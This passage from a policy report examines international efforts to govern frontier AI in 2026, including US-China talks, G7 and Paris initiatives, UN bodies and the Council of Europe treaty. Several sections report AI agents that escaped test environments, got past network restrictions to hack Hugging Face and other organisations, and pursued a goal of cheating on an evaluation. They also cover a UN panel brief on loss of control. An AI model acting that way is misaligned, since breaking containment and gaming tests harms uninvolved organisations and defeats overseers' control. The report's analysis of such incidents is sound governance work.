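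The officials in charge of the talks have also changed. Diplomats and security officials led both delegations in Geneva. In 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, who deal with each other mainly on trade, led the talks. Both are close to their presidents, and He Lifeng can presumably get decisions that a foreign ministry official could not. But they also have to settle tariffs, minerals and soybeans, and neither is an expert in testing AI models.

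### Chip controls and low trust

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government issued new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent is asking China to trust American warnings about AI, but he also helped to limit China's ability to build it. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, his department wrote the restrictions with the National Security Council.

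The governments have so far managed to keep AI safety and chips separate. The September talks on AI left chips out, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention them. This suggests that both governments see some value in the safety talks for their own sake. The talks may also not yet have required large enough concessions from either side to be worth using as a threat.

The separation may not last. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* also reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is due to end in late November. The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain, a close ally, over trade talks unrelated to AI testing. An incident channel with a rival, run by the same ministers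 who negotiate on trade, is even less protected from trade disputes.

Much also depends on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing gave The Straits Times a more useful standard for judging the agreements, which is whether they turn into working arrangements that reduce the need for presidents to step in. The Geneva talks failed by that standard, and they ended when the administration that started them left office.

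### Guardrails for two countries only

Trump accepted AI guardrails with Xi in the same week that he rejected global regulation. At the APEC summit, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good" while conceding that it had "some bad elements". Xi used the summit to call for cooperation on AI safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

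A president who thinks that international bodies would weaken America's lead can still want a promise from China, the only country that might overtake it. But an agreement between the two would be less likely to spread, because the American government would be the natural one to bring other countries in, and it dislikes the forums where this usually happens. The two countries' 2015 pledge not to steal commercial secrets by hacking did spread to other governments, partly through the G20, but the American president at the time was more willing to use such forums.

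China says it wants global cooperation, and in July 2026 it launched an organisation for that purpose with 29 countries. No major Western democracy joined. If China promoted the incident channel there and the United States offered a version to its allies, the idea might spread in two separate networks, and a warning from one might not reach the other.

Other governments may not want to copy the channel before they know what it does. They would also benefit from it without joining, because a war between the United States and China over a misread cyber attack would harm them too. But neither government has promised to tell Brazil anything if the same agent were to break into a hospital there.

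Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*. As host, Trump could offer the joint guardrails to the other G20 members, but he and Xi would first have to decide what the guardrails are.

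## Small groups that invite other countries to join

Most governments are not part of the talks between the United States and China. Some governments have tried to start with a small group of countries and let others join later, as David Victor recommended for climate change. The G7 has offered newcomers a voluntary code for AI developers. Finland and Norway have offered a political appeal, and the United States has offered a place in its technology supply chains. Canada has proposed a board, but it has not been created yet.

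### The G7's code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, when Japan hosted the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders published guiding principles and an eleven-part code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should look for risks throughout a system's life, partly by letting outsiders test it, and watch for misuse after release. They should also publish what each system can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect model weights. The risks the code covers include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and models that copy themselves.

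The code is voluntary, so the G7 needed a way to find out whether anyone followed it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started a reporting scheme to do this. Developers answer a questionnaire about their practices in seven areas, such as how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and many of the others were Japanese. The answers are easier to compare than the frameworks companies wrote after the Seoul summit, which each had their own format, but a company that answers vaguely risks little more than embarrassment.

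Countries outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. A few more have joined since. A government joins by supporting the aims of the process and agreeing to cooperate voluntarily. It doesn't have to pass a law, set up a testing institute or persuade any company to fill in the questionnaire.

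The Friends Group therefore has many members but almost no depth. Its growth is also weaker evidence of spread than it appears, because nearly all the members joined on the first day, after Japan had recruited them. A country that joined later for its own reasons, and then got its developers to report, would be much stronger evidence.

A broad group also attracts members with different worries. In a speech titled *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Norway's representative warned that criminals were using AI to defraud people and that the country couldn't stop them alone. Fraud does a lot of damage, but a code for developers of frontier models is not an obvious remedy. If the process takes up each member's main concern, it could lose its original subject, as the summits did.

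### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk of xAI, called for slower AI development.

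These incidents gave governments a stronger motive to cooperate. At Bletchley, loss of control had been a prediction that a sceptical minister could dismiss. Since then, agents had attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The next victim could be in any country, and its government might not find out until a foreign company chose to tell it.

The agents also escaped during testing, the activity most AI safety agreements are meant to encourage. Two institutes that share a test of hacking ability therefore need to agree on how to contain the model during the test. In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026),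 which relayed a Reuters story. They wrote that until better oversight exists, developers should start by keeping frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had already launched an appeal on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, so the link to the summer's incidents is explicit. The leaders made three requests:

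- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- Members of the United Nations should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

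The first request is odd because the leaders asked companies to introduce "mandatory" testing, which only governments can make mandatory. None of the leaders promised to require it in their own country.

The last request revives the common thresholds that ministers had planned to develop after the Seoul summit and then dropped. In Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk, whereas under the call, governments would meet if a model crossed a threshold. Governments should find this easier to accept, because agreeing to meet does not commit them to stopping anything. They would still have to choose the thresholds and agree on how to measure them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call specifies no thresholds and is not binding.

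Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors check nuclear material under agreements with the states they inspect. An AI institution would need similar agreements to examine models and data centres, most of which are in the United States and China.

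### What 22 signatures show

The Finnish president's page listed 22 leaders at the launch. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- **Rest of Europe:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye
- **Other regions:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

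The call stayed open to other leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, so another government may have joined by then.

Reports disagree about whether France signed. It is not on the Finnish list from the launch, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also reported that it had not signed. Still, President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI at the General Assembly that same week.

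The call gathered support quickly, which shows that the worry was widespread. Half of the 20 countries, including both founders, South Africa and Kazakhstan, had not been among the 28 that agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The call's warning about severe risk therefore reached governments that had played little part in earlier work on the subject.

The speed also shows how little the signatories had to give up. A prime minister can endorse a one-page appeal in an afternoon without consulting parliament or setting aside money. Under Elkins and Simmons's definition, the 22 signatures also don't count as spread, because the founders had coordinated them before the launch. Weber's example of people opening their umbrellas when it rains applies here too. Governments everywhere had heard about the same incidents, and some would probably have demanded better controls without prompting from Finland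 or Norway. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by pointing to risks that cross borders, not to his fellow signatories.

Only five of the ten members of the institutes' network were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Britain was not on the list, though its institute has done the most to organise joint tests. Governments will need that institute's expertise if they want to provide "trusted evaluation" to every region.

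### Without the United States and China

The two countries that host most frontier AI development did not sign the call. All three companies that disclosed break-ins that summer are American. The day after the launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

The absence of the United States and China affects each request differently. An institution that verifies what developers do would lose most of its purpose, because it could not enter most of the places where companies train frontier models. Shared incident reporting would also be weaker, because signatories could tell each other about attacks on their hospitals and ministries but would often depend on a foreign developer to explain what had happened. Common standards would be affected least, because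 signatories can agree on them among themselves and apply them to any company that wants to sell in their markets.

Access to those markets is the signatories' best source of influence, since the European Union's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell there. The European Commission may not want to go further. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the act was enough to address risks from rogue AI systems.

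Critics of the call wanted governments to use such powers immediately. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said that politicians had lost control of the companies rather than the technology. In cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, whereas the European Union and the United States could already enforce their laws on AI and computer crime. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, asked every country to license AI systems and to shut out of its market any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

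Their objection is strong where a government already has the power to act, but weaker for small countries. An American developer would hardly notice if Moldova excluded it, but would notice if 20 countries and the European Union did so together. The call might be a first step towards such a coalition, although its text contains no threat to exclude anyone.

### From New York to Paris

Seven weeks after the Finnish-Norwegian call, Macron brought together governments, companies and researchers for the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, and the Paris text cites that call, the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments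 as earlier work. The two small groups are clearly linked, but this mostly shows the same governments continuing to cooperate.

The new text was more demanding. Its signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository that could hold testing tools and results. They also accepted "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. If they keep these promises, governments without institutes will be able to use other countries' results, which the September call had only requested.

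Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so a group without the United States can still get promises from American developers. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. The promise may also require less of the American signatories than it appears to, because they agreed to follow standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and the White House had just chosen a voluntary accord with the largest developers over enforceable rules.

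The group was smaller than September's, but this only weakly supports the argument about depth and breadth, because the two appeals had different organisers. More governments took part in the Paris discussions than signed the text. According to cash's *KI-Risiken*, those taking part included the British and Japanese prime ministers, Bessent for the United States and a representative of Sierra Leone.

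The governments' published versions differ in one place, the list of areas where the signatories agreed they urgently needed results. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", which is the hardest of the four to achieve because it requires developers to let outsiders check their claims. The difference may be a drafting error, but the signatories will have to settle it if they want to build anything together.

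CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The companies had also promised shutdown mechanisms for their models. These could be useful even without legal force, but outsiders would need to be able to test whether they worked.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in September 2026 that it would make sense to have an AI safety board like the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

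Leaders of the G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis, out of an older and weaker forum. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies, along with international financial bodies. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the board cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. It relies on a sequence of steps:

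- Members look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree by consensus on what to do about them.
- G20 leaders usually endorse the most important recommendations, which commits them politically.
- Each government puts the recommendations into its own rules, and its regulators enforce them.
- Members review each other's progress, and the board publishes reports that show who has fallen behind.

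For example, every year the board publishes a list of banks whose collapse would endanger the world's financial system, using scores for features such as a bank's size and its links to other banks. Listed banks must hold extra capital equal to between 1 and 3.5 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. Although the board decides which banks to list, only a bank's home regulator can make it comply.

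### What would carry over to AI models

Without needing a treaty, a technology board could keep a similar list of developers whose models have reached a dangerous level of ability, and organise reviews in which institutes examine each other's methods. The listed developers' home governments could require outside testing before release. The reviews would suit bodies that already test models together.

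The board depends on each developer's home government to turn its recommendations into law. Suppose it lists five developers, three of them American, one Chinese and one French. If only France turns the recommendation into law, the rules change for only one of the five. The Financial Stability Board works because its members include the governments that regulate the biggest banks, and because those governments already had regulators with legal powers. Most AI safety institutes have no such powers.

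Banking supervisors also have internationally agreed ways to calculate a bank's capital, though they disagree about details. AI testers have nothing comparable yet, as the network's joint exercises showed, so a developer placed on the list because of a disputed score would have good grounds to object.

It is also unclear what the Canadian board would do. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. By contrast, the Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks. A board that tested models itself would need expert staff, secure computers and early access to every developer's models, so it would be closer to an international AI safety institute. A board that only coordinated national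 testers would be much cheaper and easier to set up, but it would depend on testers who do not always get access to models.

### The proposal in December 2026

Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after he convened a meeting of G20 ministers about AI safety. When reporters asked him the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, he cited its domestic legislation and its funding for Bengio's work on safer AI.

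On 3 December, Solomon said the need for a global AI safety board had become more urgent and that "we need to set something up very quickly". Hackers had apparently just broken into an online export control system of the Canadian government, affecting at least 4,600 people and organisations. Asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, Solomon did not answer directly but said, "We're working with our allies" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). Canada had still not named any other founding members.

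The same day, he announced 2 million dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to research cyber defence. That is useful, but it would cover little of the cost of an international testing body.

The history of the financial board is mildly encouraging. Its predecessor had existed for ten years when a crisis led governments to strengthen it within months. Governments could strengthen the network of AI safety institutes in the same way instead of starting again, and Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 would be an obvious opportunity. But in 2009 the United States was at the centre of the crisis and wanted a coordinated response, whereas Trump has rejected international regulation of AI.

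### Pax Silica

The United States has put more effort into a group of its own. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, chips and energy. Representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg, according to VOA (2026). The State Department said at the time it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to put pressure on a country.

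On 15 November 2026 those six countries signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, including software and knowledge as well as equipment. They will also protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks on which AI supply chains depend. Anews reported that they would set up working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains and security.

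None of the reported terms requires anyone to test a model, so a developer could protect its model perfectly from theft and then release it without finding out what it can do. The declaration could still make AI somewhat safer if it helps prevent theft, because a criminal group that steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

In principle, Pax Silica could do much more for safety, because its members make many of the chips and machines that frontier AI depends on. If they made access to the most advanced chips conditional on safety rules, as Belfield proposes, the group would have a stronger means of enforcement than any of the others. It has shown no sign of planning to do this.

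### What members gain by joining

A country that stays out of a safety agreement usually benefits from it anyway, as the fifth country does in the ten-country game. Supply chain agreements are different, because members can keep much of the benefit for themselves. Suppose a country that joins gets investment worth 3, available only to members, but loses the equivalent of 1 through export checks and Chinese displeasure. It gains 2 by joining, whatever the others do. If investors begin to move from outsiders to members, staying out becomes worse as the group grows.

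The San Francisco signatories expect gains of this kind. One planned working group is to create economic hubs that attract AI investment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. South Korea's representative was due to hold separate talks with Helberg the day after signing. Members may also hope for more reliable access to American technology, which would matter a great deal to the Gulf states building data centres.

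This probably explains part of the group's growth, but pressure from Washington is a plausible cause too. A government that depends on American chips or military protection may find it hard to refuse an invitation. The two causes can be hard to tell apart from outside, as they were with investment treaties. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days. Those three can refuse more easily than most, so their reasons for signing would be better evidence of what attracts members.

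The table compares what each group asked of new members and what it offered them.

| Group | Founders | Known members | What joining requires | What a member gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Friends Group | G7 | More than 50 countries and regions | Support for the aims of the process | A place in discussions |
| Call for Control | Finland, Norway | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | A leader's signature | Public support for shared demands |
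| Paris Call | France | Six governments, ten companies | Work on a common evaluation framework | Shared methods and results |
| Technology stability board | Canada (proposed) | None | Undecided | Undecided |
| San Francisco Declaration | United States | Ten countries | Protection of technology and infrastructure | Investment and safer supply chains |

The two largest groups require the least of their members. Pax Silica requires more but has still gained new members, probably because it can reward them. The Paris Call could also offer its members something outsiders lack, such as early access to sensitive test results. But its signatories want to publish as much as they safely can, and withholding a warning would make other countries less safe. A safety agreement can therefore reserve fewer benefits for its members than a supply chain agreement can.

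### China's objection to closed groups

The day after the San Francisco signing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all of humanity. She said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups.

The American side denies intending to exclude anyone. A person familiar with the matter told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the declaration contains no language singling out China. But the text refers to "economic coercion" and "non-market policies", which are common American complaints about China, and Washington released it four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The newspaper described the pact as an effort to counter China.

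China's objection has merit, even though China has an interest in weakening a group that controls technology it wants to buy and has set up its own AI organisation. Pax Silica can reward members because it can exclude others, which makes it a poor starting point for safety rules that China would also have to follow. If the United States added model testing to the group's work, Chinese developers could reasonably suspect that the tests were another way to restrict them.

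Countries can join both kinds of group. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Finnish-Norwegian call and the San Francisco Declaration. They can use one group to protect American technology and the other to ask for safety standards that apply to everyone. Asking for those standards will be harder if Beijing comes to see both groups as parts of the same American bloc.

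## The United Nations and the Council of Europe treaty

Every country can take part in the United Nations' work on AI, including China and countries with no testing institute. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but gave neither the power to make rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, wrote a binding treaty, but it was still not in force in December 2026.

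### A panel of 40 scientists

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a non-binding text on digital technology, UN members promised to create the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that they came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. They represent 37 nationalities, and no country has more than two members. The United States and China have two each, Russia and Iran have one each, and eight members are from African countries. The network of AI safety institutes, by comparison, has one African member and none from China, Russia or Latin America.

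Members serve as individuals and do not speak for their governments. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against their appointment in the General Assembly in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favour.

The panel's task is to record what scientists agree and disagree about, in a way that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It cannot inspect companies or demand documents from them. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for firm evidence of a danger, they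 may get it too late to act.

Besides frontier safety, the report covers health, jobs, farming, children's rights and the loss of languages. It represents a broad consensus, and no member has to agree with every point. The UN panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which is narrower and overlaps with the panel's report.

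### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short study on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The panel's press release about the study, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together that summer outside a laboratory.

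The agents' goal was to cheat on an evaluation, which nobody had told them to do. They had the skill to get past network restrictions, and weak security gave them the opportunity. Better security would have removed that opportunity and might have prevented this incident, but it would not have changed the agents' goal.

Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's explanation of why that goal is the harder problem. Making a system more capable can often fix mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge or skill. But if the system is pursuing the wrong goal, greater capability can make matters worse, because the system gets better at pursuing it.

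The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more cautious about the future. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It makes no recommendations, but reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cyber security as options for governments. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that several panel members criticised apocalyptic talk about AI at the launch. One of them, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, so some readers will discount her view. But Bengio, who has warned about these risks for years, also asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

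The panel had no inside access of its own and relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, and other research. It could not have written the study if both companies had disclosed nothing.

### What governments did in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Almost twice as many countries attended as endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

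The main result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
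- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these points, and none deals with testing frontier models or keeping control of them. The summary is the co-chairs' account of the discussion, so it commits the delegations to even less than a summit declaration would.

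Governments had designed the Dialogue to do this. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It cannot adopt rules, settle disputes or instruct a company. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still considered it a rare opportunity at a time when other ways for countries to cooperate were disappearing.

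The Dialogue is also slow. Delegates left Geneva about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, and they will not meet again until 3 May 2027, in New York. Companies will probably have released several new models by then.

### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI before it created these bodies. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI, and the United States was among the more than 140 co-sponsors when the Assembly adopted it on 1 July. Both passed without a vote and leave out military uses.

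The American text encouraged governments to promote testing for risks before deployment and called on them to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Natorski quotes its warning about the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI. The Chinese text focused more on sharing the benefits. It called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that China could use against American controls on chips.

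Co-sponsoring a resolution shows more support than staying silent, because a government has to put its name to the text. The United States and China, though rivals, co-sponsored each other's resolutions within four months, and their officials held the unproductive Geneva talks in between. But neither gave up anything by co-sponsoring. The United States kept its chip controls, and China did not have to open its models to foreign testers. Like other General Assembly resolutions, the two texts are not binding.

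Adoption by consensus reveals even less. It means that no government objected strongly enough to demand a vote, perhaps because the text required nothing of it. The Trump administration, for example, let the resolution creating the scientific panel pass by consensus in August 2025, but voted against appointing the panel's members six months later. Other governments learned more about American policy from the Assembly's vote on AI in nuclear command than from either of these consensus resolutions, because countries had to take sides.

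### Trump and the other leaders in September 2026

At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", but he promised to watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI two and a half years earlier, but that resolution placed no restrictions on later presidents.

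UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The day before, he had welcomed the Finnish-Norwegian call and repeated its request for an international institution, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Only governments can create and pay for such an institution.

Emmanuel Macron and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, both wanted more control over AI companies, though for different reasons. Macron said that every region should have its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses, and that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. Lula called it "an unforgivable historical omission" not to address the regulation of AI and large technology companies, and he accused a handful of firms of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Neither plan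 depends on the other. France could expand its auditing without a UN institution, while Brazil would need one, or a strong domestic law, to influence companies based abroad.

China has said since at least the 2024 talks in Geneva that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. That position is popular with developing countries and has few drawbacks for China, because UN bodies have no power over its developers. China also has its own AI organisation, so it does not rely on the UN alone.

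The panel suggested in its September study that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the responsibility of the UN Security Council. The Council discussed AI on 23 September. Unlike the General Assembly, it can make decisions that bind every member state. But the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council could impose limits on frontier developers only if both agreed.

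### What the European treaty requires

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A state that ratifies the convention must have laws or other measures that put principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and equal treatment into effect. It must ensure that people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected can get information about the system and complain. It must also make sure that someone identifies and reduces risks, require testing before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether to ban some uses.

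The treaty's full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. The rules for other private companies are looser, because each state can choose between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures". Press reports at the time described this choice as a compromise with the United States, which had wanted to leave private companies out unless a country opted to include them.

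The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices so far about how to apply the convention to companies. Norway will apply the full duties to them, and Ukraine will take other measures. The European Union will apply the duties through its AI Act, which it had already adopted. The convention therefore adds little or nothing to what an American developer selling in the EU already has to do.

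The convention also has exemptions that cover much of what frontier developers and their most sensitive customers do.

| Activity | What a state that has ratified must do |
|---|---|
| A company trains a model and tests it before release | Nothing, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| A company sells the model to the public | Apply the full duties or take other measures |
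| A ministry uses the model to decide on benefits | Apply the full duties |
| A spy agency uses it to protect national security | Nothing under the convention, although other international law still applies |
| The armed forces use it for national defence | Nothing, because defence is outside the convention |

The research exemption matters most for frontier safety, because the Bletchley and Seoul texts were largely about finding dangerous abilities before release, a stage the convention mostly does not cover. The exception for harmful testing might cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, if the agents had reached people's private data. But the United States, where OpenAI is based, has not ratified the convention.

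Because the convention exempts national security, a state could ratify it and still use a frontier model for hacking without applying any of the convention's safeguards. The exemption is understandable, since few governments would let an international body examine their intelligence work.

The convention is binding, but it leaves most decisions about frontier models to developers. It does not set a level of danger above which a company must stop, or require companies to protect their model weights. States report to a Conference of the Parties on what they have done, but the conference is not a court and cannot impose penalties.

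### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay have also signed, but China has not.

A government that signs the treaty becomes a party only when it ratifies. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026 only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

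The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more governments had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. There were no known further ratifications by December.

In the meantime, signatories have a weaker duty under the general law of treaties not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. That duty ends if a government makes clear that it will not become a party. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Signing is easy, complying is harder", 2026). Governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty before it binds them.

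Portfolio suggests several reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. Some governments may also worry that the Conference of the Parties could gradually make the treaty more demanding by developing shared expectations about what its vague duties mean.

The convention would meet both conditions for entering into force if four small signatories, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, ratified it along with the EU. Its entry into force would be a legal milestone, but these four ratifications would add no country with a frontier developer. For frontier safety, American ratification would matter far more than the next ten European ratifications. Trump's speech to the General Assembly makes it very unlikely.

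### Membership, speed and enforcement

The best argument for universal bodies is that most countries have no say anywhere else. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Rules that a few rich countries write may also be hard to extend later, because the other countries had no part in writing them.

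Critics reply that a universal body cannot make anyone comply. Chatham House writes that no international institution has made substantial progress on governing AI, and that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up, a problem that spending cuts have made worse. The dates support the charge of slowness, since the UN took 22 months to go from the Global Digital Compact to the panel's preliminary report. The Council of Europe has far fewer members, but its convention had one ratification two and a half years after adoption, so a small membership evidently does not guarantee speed when governments have to change their laws.

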